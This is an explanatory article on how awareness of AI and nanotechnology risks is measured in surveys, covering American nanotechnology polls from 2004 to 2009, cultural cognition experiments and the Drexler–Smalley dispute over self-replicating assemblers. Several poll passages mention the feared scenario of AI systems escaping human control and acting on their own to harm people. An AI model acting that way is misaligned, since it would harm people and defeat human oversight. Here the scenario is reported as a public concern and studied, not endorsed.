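# Awareness of AI and nanotechnology risks, and why many people and industry workers have not engaged with them

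## Which risks are meant, and how awareness and engagement are measured

Nanotechnology is the design and use of materials and devices with structures of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre). Artificial intelligence (AI) is the building of computer systems that do mental work such as writing, planning or programming. Both have drawn warnings of serious harm, some from the scientists and engineers who develop them. The gravest warnings are of human extinction. People who give these warnings often complain that the public and many industry workers have not engaged with the risks. How true this is depends on the group and the year. For example, *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026) and other news reports showed that concern about AI rose sharply in 2026.

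### Three kinds of risk

Manufacturers already use engineered nanomaterials, which are deliberately made with nanoscale structures, in sunscreens, coatings and composites. The toxicological concern is that very small particles may travel deep into the lungs, or spread through soil and water, and do damage that larger pieces of the same substance would not. People are exposed to these materials now, but how much harm follows is an empirical question, and the answer differs by material.

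Molecular manufacturing is a proposal to build objects atom by atom with programmable nanoscale machines. Someone might use these machines to make weapons, or self-copying machines might replicate out of control and, in the extreme "grey goo" scenario, consume the environment. Nobody has built such a system, so these risks are entirely projected.

Advanced AI could cause a catastrophe if people used it to do harm on a vast scale or if humans lost control of it. People already misuse AI systems, but an existential catastrophe (human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects) is a projection. Survey respondents can distinguish misuse from loss of control. *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a September 2026 CBS News poll in which most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and an even larger share worried that people would use the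 models to harm others.

General survey questions do not distinguish between these risks. According to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), 52% of American adults in June 2026 felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 71% expected AI to leave the country with fewer jobs. The 52% can include both a driver who fears for his job and a student who fears human extinction. Likewise, when asked about "the risks of nanotechnology", one respondent may be thinking of sunscreen and another of self-replicating machines.

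### From awareness to engagement

Awareness means having heard of a technology, or of a particular risk from it. A person can be aware of the technology but not the risk, for example by using a chatbot every day without ever having heard the argument that its successors might escape human control. Concern means being worried about the risk, and it is *prompted* if the pollster's question named the risk. Salience is how important someone considers the issue compared with others, for instance when deciding how to vote. Engagement means acting on the risk by learning about it, speaking up, changing one's work, or campaigning or voting on it.

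Dana, an invented survey respondent, is a bookkeeper in Ohio who has heard a scientist argue on a podcast that AI could slip out of human control. When a pollster asks how worried she is about that, she sincerely answers "very". When the pollster asks which issue matters most for her vote, she says the cost of health insurance. She has not read further about AI or written to her senator, and a month later she votes for the candidate with the better insurance plan without knowing that candidate's views on AI. Dana is aware of the risk and concerned about it, but she has not engaged with it. It would be accurate to count her both among the Americans who fear AI and among those who do nothing about it.

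Not everyone goes through these steps in this order. For example, a technician who wears a respirator around carbon nanotubes because the factory requires it has acted on a risk, but may not be worried about it.

Health psychologists have a more detailed version of the same idea, the precaution adoption process model, which has seven stages. A person is at first unaware of a protective action, then knows of it but has not considered it for herself, then tries to decide whether to take it. She may decide against it, or decide to do it, do it, and keep it up. *Experimental evidence for stages of health behavior change* (1998) describes a test of the model on radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses and can be detected with a home kit. The experimenters expected that a message about high local risk would move homeowners who were still undecided, and that easy instructions on how to test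 would move those who had already decided to test. The instructions were relatively better at getting people who had decided to test to order kits than at getting undecided people to decide.

If that carries over to AI, Dana does not need another podcast. It may not carry over far, because a radon test is a single task that a homeowner can complete, and no such kit exists for a runaway AI system. But the model still distinguishes a person who has never thought about acting from one who has thought about it and decided not to. Most opinion polls record both as people who did nothing.

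### What surveyors ask at each step

Surveys can measure awareness with closed or open questions. A closed question has a fixed set of answers. For example, a pollster can ask how much people have heard about nanotechnology and offer "a lot", "some", "a little" or "nothing". The result relies on respondents to report their own awareness accurately. An open question lets people answer in their own words, so it can test *unprompted* awareness, which is whether someone names a risk that the question does not mention. The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that works on public awareness of existential risks, asks Americans to list three events that could cause human extinction within the next 100 years. It counts anyone who lists AI, robots or computers as aware and everyone else as unaware, including a person who writes only "technology".

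This test is strict. Someone who knows the argument that AI could cause human extinction but puts it fourth, after nuclear war, a pandemic and an asteroid, counts as unaware. The measure therefore mixes awareness with something closer to how readily the risk comes to mind. The question also prompts respondents to some extent, because it mentions extinction.

Surveys mostly measure concern with rating scales, from "very worried" to "not at all worried", or with a choice between opposed feelings, such as the Pew question on concern and excitement. Some ask people to agree or disagree with a statement. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* warns against the agree-disagree format because less educated and less informed respondents tend to agree with whatever statement they hear. On a subject as unfamiliar as molecular manufacturing, this tendency could make respondents seem much more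 worried than they are, or much calmer if the statement is reassuring.

Salience is harder to measure. The usual tool is an open question about the most important problem facing the country, and Gallup's *Most Important Problem* tracks the answers month by month. In autumn 2026, 1% of Americans named computers or technology, against 26% who named government. Gallup lists no separate category for AI, so an answer like "AI taking our jobs" might be counted under employment. A more basic problem is that the answers mostly reflect how badly people think things are going, and much less how important they consider the subject. Jennings and Wlezien (2011), in *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?*, found that this holds even when people are asked for the most important *issue* instead, and that the two versions get strikingly similar answers. They wrote, "An effective measure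 of issue importance remains elusive."

Answers of this kind also change when the issue itself has not. Good Authority, a site where political scientists write for general readers, gives the example of an economic crisis that temporarily distracts voters from immigration. It adds that some researchers doubt how well the importance people state in a survey predicts their vote. A low figure for AI therefore shows that other problems come to mind first, but people may still worry a good deal about AI.

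Engagement is in principle the most concrete step, but surveyors usually measure it by asking people what they have done. People want to look good, and Pew Research Center notes that they may overstate their church attendance, charitable giving and how likely they are to vote. Someone who says she has "looked into" the dangers of AI may have read one headline. Where they exist, records of turnout, signatures on an open letter, resignations or changes to a factory's ventilation are better measures.

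### Why a question that names a risk yields a higher figure

Survey answers can depend on whether respondents are offered a list of options, as a poll on a subject other than technology shows. After the 2008 presidential election, Pew Research Center asked voters which one issue had mattered most to them. The economy was the answer of 58% of those who were offered a list of five issues, compared with 35% of those who answered in their own words. Only 8% of the first group gave an answer that was not on the list, compared with 43% of the second.

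Part of the reason is that recalling a risk is harder than recognising one. To answer an open question, Dana has to think of AI herself, within a few seconds, from among everything that might go wrong in the world. If the pollster names AI, she only has to recognise that it worries her. Concrete wording can also raise the share of people who choose an answer. In January 2002, when Pew Research Center asked whether the president should focus on domestic or foreign policy, 34% chose foreign policy. When the question offered "the war on terrorism" instead of foreign policy, 52% chose it.

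For AI, the nearest comparison comes from two British surveys. In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked about 1,450 British adults to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years, and estimated from the answers that 9% of the public would mention AI. A year earlier, the polling firm YouGov let people choose up to three causes from a list, and about 17% chose robots or AI. Climate change showed the opposite pattern, with 58% writing it down unprompted and only 38% picking it from YouGov's list. Rethink Priorities notes that almost all its respondents gave three answers, while YouGov's seem to have picked about two, which would lower every percentage in the YouGov poll. The result for AI is more telling because its percentage was higher in the YouGov poll despite this effect.

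Rethink Priorities suggests two explanations and calls both speculative. People may not think of extinction by AI on their own, but find it plausible once someone suggests it. Or they may think of it but not mention it because it sounds silly, until seeing it on a pollster's list makes it seem respectable. If the second explanation is right, open questions undercount people who are already worried. These two polls are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

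The gap was much wider in October 2026, when ABC News, the Washington Post and the polling firm Ipsos asked Americans to rate a series of possible consequences of AI. According to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, while the figure in Gallup's open question was 1%. The two results are compatible because the questions differ in more than the prompt. The October poll asked about a possible future event and let people rate many risks as high, while Gallup asked for the top problem now. Dana could answer both honestly and be counted in the 33% but not the 1%. Schuman, Ludwig and Krosnick (1986) examined the same kind of gap for the nuclear threat in *The perceived threat of nuclear war, salience and open questions*.

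The prompted figure better shows how people might react if the risk became news, while the unprompted figure better shows what is on their minds when nobody has raised it. Even an open question loses its value if it comes late in the questionnaire, because people tend to repeat whatever earlier questions mentioned. A rise over time is meaningful only if the pollster kept the question's wording, and preferably its position, the same.

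### Who answers

Pollsters survey a sample of people to draw conclusions about a whole population. For a probability sample, they select people at random from a list that covers nearly everyone, typically of home addresses or telephone numbers, so they know each person's chance of selection. Many pollsters now invite the people they select to join a standing panel that takes surveys online. An opt-in panel consists of volunteers, whom companies recruit through advertisements or websites that pay for answers. Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* (2023) tested three panels of each type against 28 figures from high-quality government data. The probability panels' estimates were off by an average of 2.6 percentage points, and the opt-in panels' by 5.8.

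The margin of error for a random sample shows how far chance alone is likely to throw a result off. For a share *p* in a simple random sample of *n* people, the usual margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 300 people and a share of 34%, that gives about 5 points either way. The formula assumes random selection, which volunteer, or opt-in, samples do not provide. For this reason, the American Association for Public Opinion Research, quoted in *Opt-in Online Research* (Langer, 2026), says that reporting a margin of sampling error for an opt-in sample is misleading. Pollsters correct volunteer samples by weighting, which means counting answers from underrepresented groups more heavily. Weighting works only to the extent that the volunteers resemble the other members of their group on the matter in question, and OPRE (2024), a research office of the US government, cautions that such assumptions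 can be hard to justify.

Opt-in surveys may still be useful for tracking change. The Existential Risk Observatory found that 34% of its 300 online volunteers listed AI in 2026, up from 24% in December 2025. It puts little weight on the 34% by itself and more on the rise, which is reasonable if the same sort of people keep volunteering. But a sample can be so self-selected that its results don't apply to anyone else. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median risk estimate of 70% among 89 people after they attended a Harvard discussion of a book on AI extinction, a figure that doesn't represent opinion at Harvard, let alone among the public.

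Random selection does not remove the other great difficulty, which is that most people decline to answer. The response rate is the share of selected people who take part. Non-response bias is the error that arises if those who take part differ from those who do not, and for a simple percentage it equals

(1 − response rate) × (respondents' figure − non-respondents' figure).

Suppose that 5% of the people a pollster selects respond, and that 50% of them are worried about AI, compared with 40% of everyone else. The poll will show 50% when the true figure is 40.5%, and a larger sample would not remove this 9.5-point error. The low response rate would not bias the result if both groups were equally worried, but the pollster rarely knows how many non-respondents are worried.

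Verasight, which sells surveys and so has an interest in the matter, cites an analysis of 355 surveys of likely voters before the 2020 election. All 81 surveys that used probability samples overestimated Joe Biden's share of the vote, and their average error was larger than that of the non-probability surveys. This is in tension with Pew's benchmark results, though voters' choices in one election are a narrower test than 28 facts about adults in general.

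Pew's result on voter turnout matters more for the study of engagement than its averages do. All three probability panels overstated 2020 turnout by 8 or 9 points, which fits an earlier Pew Research Center finding that people active in civic life are overrepresented on its panel. People who like answering surveys also seem more inclined to take part in other activities, so surveys probably exaggerate how many Americans would write to a legislator about AI or attend a meeting about nanotechnology. Open-ended questions narrow the sample further because some panel members skip them, and Pew Research Center's *Nonresponse rates on open-ended survey questions vary by demographic group, other factors* (2023) shows that some groups do so more than others.

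### Two readings of non-engagement

Accurate measurements may show that a group is aware of a risk, and perhaps worried about it, but inactive. There are two ways to interpret this. One is that its members are failing to respond to something they should take seriously, because they have not thought it through, avoid thinking about it, or are waiting for others to act. The other is that they have reasonably judged the risk to be small, remote, or outside their control.

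Acting is worthwhile for a person if *d* × *V* > *c*, where *d* is how much her own action lowers the probability of the harm, *V* is how bad the harm would be for what she cares about, and *c* is what she gives up in time, money or standing by acting. She cannot lower a probability by more than its size, so *d* is tiny if the risk is tiny. But *d* is also tiny if the risk is large and she has little or no influence on it. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, on AI: "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." He may be right, but it would not follow that the danger is slight, or that thousands of people in his position could do nothing together.

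Judging the risk to be small is a separate matter, and some experts do so. When researchers at University College London asked AI researchers in more than 90 countries what worried them most about AI, 3.4% of 3,718 answers concerned existential risk. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that respondents tended to see today's systems as normal technology. Because the question asked only for the greatest worry, the other 96.6% of answers includes some from people who think the danger is real but worry more about something else.

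A survey alone cannot settle which reading is correct, because the answer depends partly on how large the risk is. It can help to find out whether people have considered the risk at all, whether they change their minds when they learn more, and whether they act when offered an easy and effective way to do so. To estimate the risk from a nanomaterial, toxicologists can test it on cells and animals and measure the dust in a factory. People who argue about molecular manufacturing or AI beyond human control have to reason about machines that nobody has built yet. On these risks, an informed person can stay inactive for reasons that another informed person considers plainly mistaken.

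## The American public and nanotechnology, 2004 to 2009

Pollsters began asking Americans about nanotechnology when most had never heard of it, although shops already sold tennis balls, sunscreens and clothes made with nanomaterials. In 2004 Michael Cobb, a political scientist, and Jane Macoubrie surveyed a representative national sample of 1,536 adults by telephone. Interviewers explained that nanotechnology means manipulating materials at the level of atoms and molecules, and ended the call with three true-or-false statements, one of which was that industry already used nanotechnology in products on sale. Respondents got one of the three right on average. Random guessing would average one and a half, so many people presumably admitted they did not know. *Nanotechnology and the Public* (Flagg, 2005) reviewed this survey and other early studies.

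Americans were much less familiar with nanotechnology than with genetically modified food or stem cell research. In a 2005 survey of 1,200 Americans that Flagg describes, 42% said they were very or somewhat familiar with nanotechnology, even after hearing a definition. For genetically modified food, 66% said so without a definition, and for stem cell research, 83% did after hearing one. Across the early surveys, Flagg found that people felt mostly positive about nanotechnology, with little worry or anger. The risks they feared most were to their privacy and health.

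### The Hart polls

The Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies was a partnership between the Woodrow Wilson International Center for Scholars, a research institute in Washington, and the Pew Charitable Trusts, a foundation. From 2006 it paid the polling firm Peter D. Hart Research Associates to telephone about 1,000 American adults each year. Interviewers asked, "How much have you heard about nanotechnology?", and respondents could answer "a lot", "some", "just a little" or "nothing at all". In the first three years, interviewers then asked whether the benefits would outweigh the risks, without telling respondents what nanotechnology was.

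Most of the figures below come from Peter D. Hart Research Associates' *Awareness Of And Attitudes Toward Nanotechnology And Federal Regulatory Agencies* (2007) and *Awareness Of And Attitudes Toward Nanotechnology And Synthetic Biology* (2008), and from *Nanotechnology, Synthetic Biology, & Public Opinion* (2009), which the firm published as Hart Research Associates. The rest of the 2006 column comes from a Wilson Center press release, *Public Awareness of Nano Grows*. The 2009 report has no figures on the risks and benefits of nanotechnology.

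| | 2006 | 2007 | 2008 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults interviewed | 1,014 | 1,014 | 1,003 | 1,001 |
| Heard a lot | 10% | 6% | 7% | 9% |
| Heard some | 20% | 21% | 17% | 22% |
| Heard just a little | 27% | 29% | 26% | 31% |
| Heard nothing at all | 42% | 42% | 49% | 37% |
| Benefits will outweigh risks | 15% | 18% | 20% | – |
| Risks will outweigh benefits | 7% | 6% | 7% | – |
| About equal | 35% | 25% | 25% | – |
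| Not sure | 43% | 51% | 48% | – |

The press releases are less reliable than the reports. According to an endnote in the 2007 report, the 2006 release swapped two figures. The correct figures are 7% of Americans who thought the risks would outweigh the benefits and 35% who thought the two would be about equal. The error makes it look as if more than a third of the public was worried in 2006 and nearly all of them stopped worrying within a year. Another release, Pew Charitable Trusts' *Nanotech and Synbio*, dates the first Hart poll to 2004, two years too early.

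With samples of this size, a difference of about four points or more between two polls is unlikely to be due to chance. The share who had heard a lot or some fell from 30% in 2006 to 24% in 2008, then returned to 31% in 2009, while the share who had heard nothing rose by seven points and then fell by twelve. So awareness did change from year to year, and slightly fewer people were wholly unaware in 2009 than in 2006, but the group who had heard more than a little was no larger. The project's count of consumer products made with nanotechnology passed 500 in 2007, according to *Poll reveals public awareness of nanotech stuck at low level* (2007), and 1,000 by 2009. Andrew Maynard, the project's chief science adviser, complained in Pew Charitable Trusts' *Nanotechnology and Synthetic Biology* (2009) that awareness had "barely moved a nanometer".

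The people most likely to use some products containing nanomaterials knew the least about nanotechnology. In 2008, 64% of women aged 50 and over had heard nothing about it, although Peter D. Hart Research Associates pointed out that women bought most of the anti-ageing creams and other cosmetics that already contained nanomaterials. Awareness also varied widely with education and income. In 2009, 45% of college graduates had heard a lot or some about nanotechnology, compared with 13% of people who had not gone beyond high school.

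In 2007, 73% of respondents told Hart's interviewers that they would need more information about health risks and benefits before using food containers enhanced with nanotechnology, and 62% said the same about food enhanced with it. Respondents expressed this concern when prompted, which does not show that any of them later checked a label.

### What an opinion about an unfamiliar technology is worth

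Terre Satterfield of the University of British Columbia and four colleagues pooled the results of 22 surveys from North America, Europe and Japan in a meta-analysis. People who saw more benefits than risks outnumbered those who saw more risks by three to one. But 44% had no opinion, according to *Public attitudes to nanotechnology* (2009), a university summary of the work. "You don't normally get that reluctance," Satterfield said. Earlier research had suggested that people tend to regard new and unknown technologies as risky, but people did not generally see nanotechnology that way.

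The three-to-one ratio therefore describes only people who took a side, and how many people take a side depends heavily on the question. In Hart's poll of August 2006, 22% took a side, and the other 78% were unsure or thought the risks and benefits would be about equal. Four months later a team led by Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, asked about 1,500 Americans a similar question online, and 89% took a side. Kahan's team first described nanotechnology to them in two sentences. The team offered no "about equal" answer and told respondents to skip any question they were unsure about. Before that day, 53% had never heard of nanotechnology, by their own account. Even if the 11% without an opinion all came from that group, 42% of the sample had judged the risks and benefits of something they had just learned existed.

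Kahan, Slovic and colleagues observe in *Affect, Values, and Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* that people "readily form opinions" on nanotechnology despite knowing little about it. A brief from Pew Charitable Trusts (2009) describes the first reaction as driven by affect, an immediate good or bad feeling. An opinion formed this way is sincere, and it can reveal how a person feels about new technology in general. But it is weak evidence that she has weighed risks such as inhaled particles against benefits such as stronger tennis rackets, and even weaker evidence of what she would think after a week of bad news.

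Hart's interviewers found that a short statement could change such answers. They asked about risks and benefits, read the statement aloud, and asked the question again. The benefits in the statement included stain-resistant clothing, faster computers and new ways to treat disease. The risks were that some nanomaterials might damage the environment or harm people who breathed them in, and that invisible monitoring devices might threaten privacy and national security. The statement did not mention self-replicating machines or grey goo, so the answers don't measure concern about either.

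In 2008 the share who were unsure fell from 48% to 9% after the statement. The share who expected benefits to outweigh risks rose from 20% to 30%, but the share who expected risks to outweigh benefits rose more, from 7% to 23%. This shift toward expecting more risk than benefit was largest among people who had heard nothing about nanotechnology before the call, rising from 5% to 29%.

This does not prove that information makes people worry. Most of these people had no prior view, so their second answer may be as weakly held as their first. Kahan's team also objected that people who are asked the same question twice, with new information in between, may change their answer partly to seem open-minded.

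### An experiment on information and values

People who already knew about nanotechnology tended to like it. In Hart's 2008 poll, 49% of those who had heard a lot expected the benefits to outweigh the risks, compared with 8% of those who had heard nothing. In its 2006 release, the Wilson Center cited a similar result as support for experts who believed that open discussion and information would make the public feel positive about nanotechnology. *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2008) uses the term "familiarity hypothesis" for the idea that support will probably grow as awareness grows. People who want to warn the public about a technology often assume the opposite, that anyone who learns of the dangers will become concerned, but both views assume that information moves everyone in the same direction.

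Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2008), in *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, tested the familiarity hypothesis against a rival, cultural cognition, which is the tendency to judge risks in ways that fit the values of one's social group. The proposed mechanism is that people find it easier to believe that conduct they admire is safe and conduct they disapprove of is dangerous than the reverse. Someone who values free markets has a motive to doubt an industrial hazard, because admitting it would justify restrictions on business, while someone who blames industry for inequality has a motive to believe in it. If this is right, giving these two people the same information about nanotechnology should make their views diverge.

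The experimenters surveyed 1,862 adults from a standing online panel of about 40,000 in December 2006 and weighted the sample to match the national population. They measured values on two scales. Twelve questions placed each person between hierarchy and egalitarianism, roughly according to whether he or she accepted differences of rank and authority or wanted more equality. Another eighteen placed each person between individualism, which leaves people to fend for themselves, and communitarianism, which puts the needs of the group first. They used the two scales together to sort everyone into four types.

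About 1,500 people then read only the two-sentence description of nanotechnology. The remaining 350 or so also read two paragraphs, one on benefits and one on risks, in random order. The wording was almost identical to the statement in the Hart polls. Everyone chose among four answers, from "the risks of nanotechnology will greatly outweigh its benefits" to the reverse. The researchers scored the answers from 1 to 4, with higher scores for more benefit and a midpoint of 2.5. They compared separate groups and asked each person only once, so nobody could change an answer to please them.

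| Average score | Description only | With benefits and risks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 | −0.01 |
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 | +0.16 |
| Egalitarian individualists | 2.56 | 2.60 | +0.04 |
| Hierarchical communitarians | 2.63 | 2.47 | −0.16 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 | −0.16 |

On average the information made no difference, which counts equally against the familiarity hypothesis and the idea that balanced information alarms people. But some people became more favourable and others less. Among people who had read only the description, egalitarian communitarians were slightly more favourable than hierarchical individualists, by 0.08 points. Among those who had read about benefits and risks, hierarchical individualists were more favourable by 0.24 points. The gap between the two types therefore shifted by 0.32 points, about a tenth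 of the scale's full range.

People who knew about nanotechnology had been very favourable towards it in every poll. Within the larger group, 81% of those who had heard some or a lot about it thought that the benefits would outweigh the risks, compared with 47% of the rest. But the people who knew about nanotechnology were also less worried about private guns, mad cow disease, nuclear power, pornography and gay marriage. Reading about nanotechnology is very unlikely to have reduced anyone's fear of mad cow disease, so it is much more likely that a third factor made the same people relaxed about risks in general and curious about new technology. Kahan said in Pew Charitable Trusts' *Nanotechnology* (2008) that people who are enthusiastic about technology tend to learn about it before others do.

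Individualist values, education, sex and race all predicted who had heard of nanotechnology. Kahan and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate that a white man with a doctorate and strongly individualist views had a 63% chance of having heard some or a lot about it, compared with 10% for an African American who was otherwise average. The first people to learn about a technology can differ this much from the rest of the public, so their reactions are a poor guide to how everyone else will react.

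This second finding seems to me more secure than the first.

The polarisation result rests on small differences and lenient tests. The researchers used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction, so a result that barely passes at the usual 5% level would pass only at 10% on the stricter two-tailed test. The split between hierarchical and egalitarian people was not significant at 5% even on the one-tailed test. If the four types were equally common, only about 90 people of each type read the extra paragraphs. The abstract of the journal version, *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology*, makes the result look stronger because it describes all 1,862 people as having received the balanced information.

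The results also leave it unclear which differences between people mattered. Hierarchical and egalitarian communitarians shifted towards seeing more risk by the same amount, so attitudes to hierarchy made no difference among them. The widest gap was racial. Black respondents who read the information scored 0.30 points lower than those who did not, while white respondents who read it scored 0.09 points higher. Kahan's team regards this as consistent with its theory because race and cultural values are correlated, but comparing group averages cannot show which of them caused the gap.

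Kahan, Slovic and colleagues went on to test whether it matters who makes an argument about nanotechnology, in an experiment with some 1,600 adults described in *Biased Assimilation, Polarization, and Cultural Credibility*. A later national survey by Cobb comes closer to an independent check on the effects of information, though it concerned medical uses of nanotechnology and the enhancement of human abilities. NC State, his university, reported that people who already knew of nanotechnology became more supportive when they heard about risks as well as benefits. Among people who had never heard of it, hearing about risks lowered support, but not by much. Responses in Cobb's survey differed by prior knowledge, whereas Kahan's team had emphasised values. Both studies found that the same facts about risk can have opposite effects on different people, and that reading two paragraphs of information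 does not cause panic.

Informing people may still be useful despite these two results. A person who has never heard of a risk cannot act on it, and a short text in an online survey is a weak substitute for months of news or a conversation with a trusted doctor. Kahan's experiment also measured opinions only a few minutes after people read the text, and it did not require them to act. But the experiment does undermine the expectation that the public will draw one conclusion from a campaign that supplies neutral facts.

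### Why awareness stayed low

Satterfield and her colleagues pointed to the Chernobyl accident and deaths from mad cow disease as events that had turned opinion quickly, whereas nanotechnology "hasn't made big news". In *The slings and arrows of communication on nanotechnology*, Simons, Zimmer and colleagues (2009) argued that people saw little risk because they had no vivid, frightening images of what might go wrong. They attributed the public's favourable attitude to hope and fascination, with little knowledge, and expected that news of actual harm could change it. David Rejeski, who directed the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, feared in 2007 that "even a false alarm about safety or health" might destroy public confidence.

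What media coverage there was gave more attention to potential benefits than to risks, according to *Scientists’ social representations of nanotechnology*, which cites earlier work on news reporting. The coverage also reached a limited audience. Respondents to the Hart polls who had heard most about nanotechnology were the most likely to name magazines and journals as their source, which suggests that they were already interested in science.

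People also learned little about nanotechnology from shopping. American manufacturers generally did not have to disclose nanomaterials on labels, so a customer could use a sunscreen for years without learning that it contained any. The word "nano" was a poor guide to the technology. Flagg's examples of its use include the iPod nano, a toy called Nano Bloks, and a steak sauce bottle sold with a promise of the last "nano-fraction of a half drop". In one survey of 1,500 people that she reviewed, 1% could define "nano" as a billionth, and some thought it was a Spanish word or a name for a grandmother.

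Most Americans in these years had few occasions to think about the risks of nanotechnology, which were invisible, spread across hundreds of unrelated products and not linked to any known victim. This is a simpler explanation for their lack of engagement than denial or apathy. The large group who had heard nothing about nanotechnology were still at the first stage of the precaution adoption model, so they had not yet made any decision about whether to act.

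Awareness did not rise much afterwards. The Wilson Center's *Poll* found that in August 2010 one in three Americans had heard a lot or some about nanotechnology, the highest level in five years of polling. SCIMEP's *Public Perceptions of Nanotechnology* (2015), from a research group at the University of Wisconsin, found that 74% of respondents were uninformed about the subject and 17% felt informed. In the same survey, 62% answered at most one of three factual questions correctly, while 59% said nanotechnology was not an important issue and 22% said it was. At least 33% of respondents must therefore have called nanotechnology unimportant while being uninformed about it.

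Kahan's team had warned that nanotechnology could cause a lasting political conflict, as nuclear power had, because people outside an experiment choose information that suits their values. But people could only do this once they had come across information about nanotechnology, and by 2015 most still had not.

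## The dispute over self-replicating nanomachines

While most Americans had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology, a small number of scientists and engineers were arguing about whether it could destroy life on Earth. K. Eric Drexler, then a research affiliate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), began the argument in 1986 with his book *Engines of Creation*. He used "nanotechnology" to mean what he later called molecular manufacturing, in which devices called molecular assemblers would hold reactive molecules in exactly the right positions to bond. According to Baum's *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (2003), Drexler hoped that assemblers would make almost anything without pollution, bring people close to immortality and open the solar system to colonists.

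A single assembler, placing a few molecules at a time, would produce almost nothing, so a manufacturer would want it to build more assemblers first. The danger comes from this ability to self-replicate. If a machine copied itself once an hour and every copy did the same, there would be about 17 million machines (2²⁴) after a day and about 280 trillion after two. The doubling would end only when the machines ran out of material or energy, or when something destroyed them. Drexler warned that tough artificial "bacteria" might out-compete real ones, spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust within days. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a technical work on such devices, uses the term "global ecophagy", the eating of the world's living matter, instead of the more common "grey goo".

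Drexler thought that assemblers were inevitable, so he wanted society to examine the dangers in advance. He also argued that the risk of abuse made vigorous research by the United States and its allies imperative. He co-founded the Foresight Institute in Palo Alto, California, to help people prepare. For several years hardly anyone publicly questioned whether the machines could work. Around 1990, a magazine published a debate over the technical details between Drexler and Simson Garfinkel, a science journalist. The introduction welcomed Garfinkel's challenge with evident relief, noting that such critiques had until then been "nonexistent in the public discourse".

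### An engineer who had forgotten the dangers

Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought grey goo to a much larger audience in April 2000 with *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay in *Wired* magazine (Joy, 2000). He grouped nanotechnology with genetic engineering and robotics because all three might produce things that copy themselves. A bomb explodes only once, he wrote, but "one bot can become many". He also thought these technologies harder to contain than nuclear weapons, which require rare materials and closely guarded information. He warned that a small group with the right knowledge might be able to make a nanotechnological weapon, perhaps one that harmed only people with certain genes, and that a simple laboratory accident might release grey goo.

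Joy had known about the danger for more than ten years. He read *Engines of Creation* in the mid-1980s, and it calmed him, because if such progress was inevitable, he did not need to stay up all night solving problems now. He enjoyed asking people to design a vampire with nanotechnology and, for extra credit, an antidote. In 1989 he told a nanotechnology conference that scientists could not ignore the ethical issues. Then physicists convinced him that the technology might not work, or at least not soon, and he turned to developing the software that became Java. In the summer of 1999 the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that electronics on the scale of single molecules had become practical. Joy reread Drexler's book and was "dismayed to realize how little" he had remembered of its long section on dangers.

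Both explanations for non-engagement fit part of this account. Joy had asked people who knew more physics than he did, and it was reasonable to put the problem aside when they told him it was remote. But he also remembered only the hopeful half of the book, and they had not advised him to ignore the rest.

Joy blamed other people's calm partly on a habit of accepting each new technology without question, and partly on money, because companies were developing these technologies for sale and there was "no profit in publicizing the dangers". Markoff (2000) wrote that Joy was departing from the industry's usual optimism and self-congratulation. Joy wanted scientists and engineers to relinquish some technologies altogether, and The Register (2000) reported that he suggested a verification regime like the one for biological weapons. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose predictions had first alarmed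 Joy, rejected the proposal. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) argued that the technologies would come anyway and that ethical guidelines and responsible oversight were a better response.

The weak point of Joy's essay was its forecast that the breakthrough to assemblers was "quite likely within the next 20 years", which he based on the news that single molecules could serve as circuit elements. A molecule that conducts a current is far from a machine that picks up other molecules and builds with them. Joy connected the two mainly by arguing that profits from molecular electronics would draw investment into all kinds of nanotechnology.

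### Could an assembler work?

Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University, had won the 1996 Nobel Prize for the discovery of fullerenes, a family of carbon molecules. He was also a leading advocate of a national research programme in nanotechnology. His September 2001 article in Scientific American, *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, addressed how soon Drexler's tiny robots would appear, and its heading gave the answer as "never".

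Smalley had two objections, which he called fat fingers and sticky fingers. When two molecules react, several atoms around the new bond move at once. Smalley assumed that an assembler would need a separate manipulator, or finger, to control each of these atoms. The fingers would also be made of atoms, so they would be too fat to fit together in such a small space. They would also be too sticky, because an atom would bond to the finger carrying it and the finger could not let it go. Smalley wrote that putting every atom in its place "would require magic fingers", in a passage quoted by the Foresight Institute.

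Drexler answered in an open letter, which the magazine *Chemical & Engineering News* printed in December 2003 with three further letters between the two men. He said Smalley had refuted a machine nobody had proposed. An assembler would bring a whole reactive molecule to the object under construction, rather than hold atoms one by one. The bonds within the molecule would keep its atoms together. In one of Drexler's designs, a tool carries a small carbon-bearing molecule to its target and lets it react there. The tool then twists by 90 degrees to break one of the two bonds still holding the carbon, and pulls to break the other. On this view, a designer can solve the stickiness problem by choosing the right molecules.

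Smalley was pleased that Drexler agreed tiny fingers could not place single atoms, but he thought whole molecules would be even harder to place, because each contains several atoms to control. Drexler had also said that enzymes and ribosomes need no such fingers. Enzymes are proteins that speed up and steer reactions in living cells, and ribosomes are the parts of cells that build proteins. Smalley replied that both work only in water, and that living things cannot make steel, silicon crystals or most of the other materials of modern industry. An assembler that worked without water, he argued, would need a kind of chemistry that had eluded chemists for centuries.

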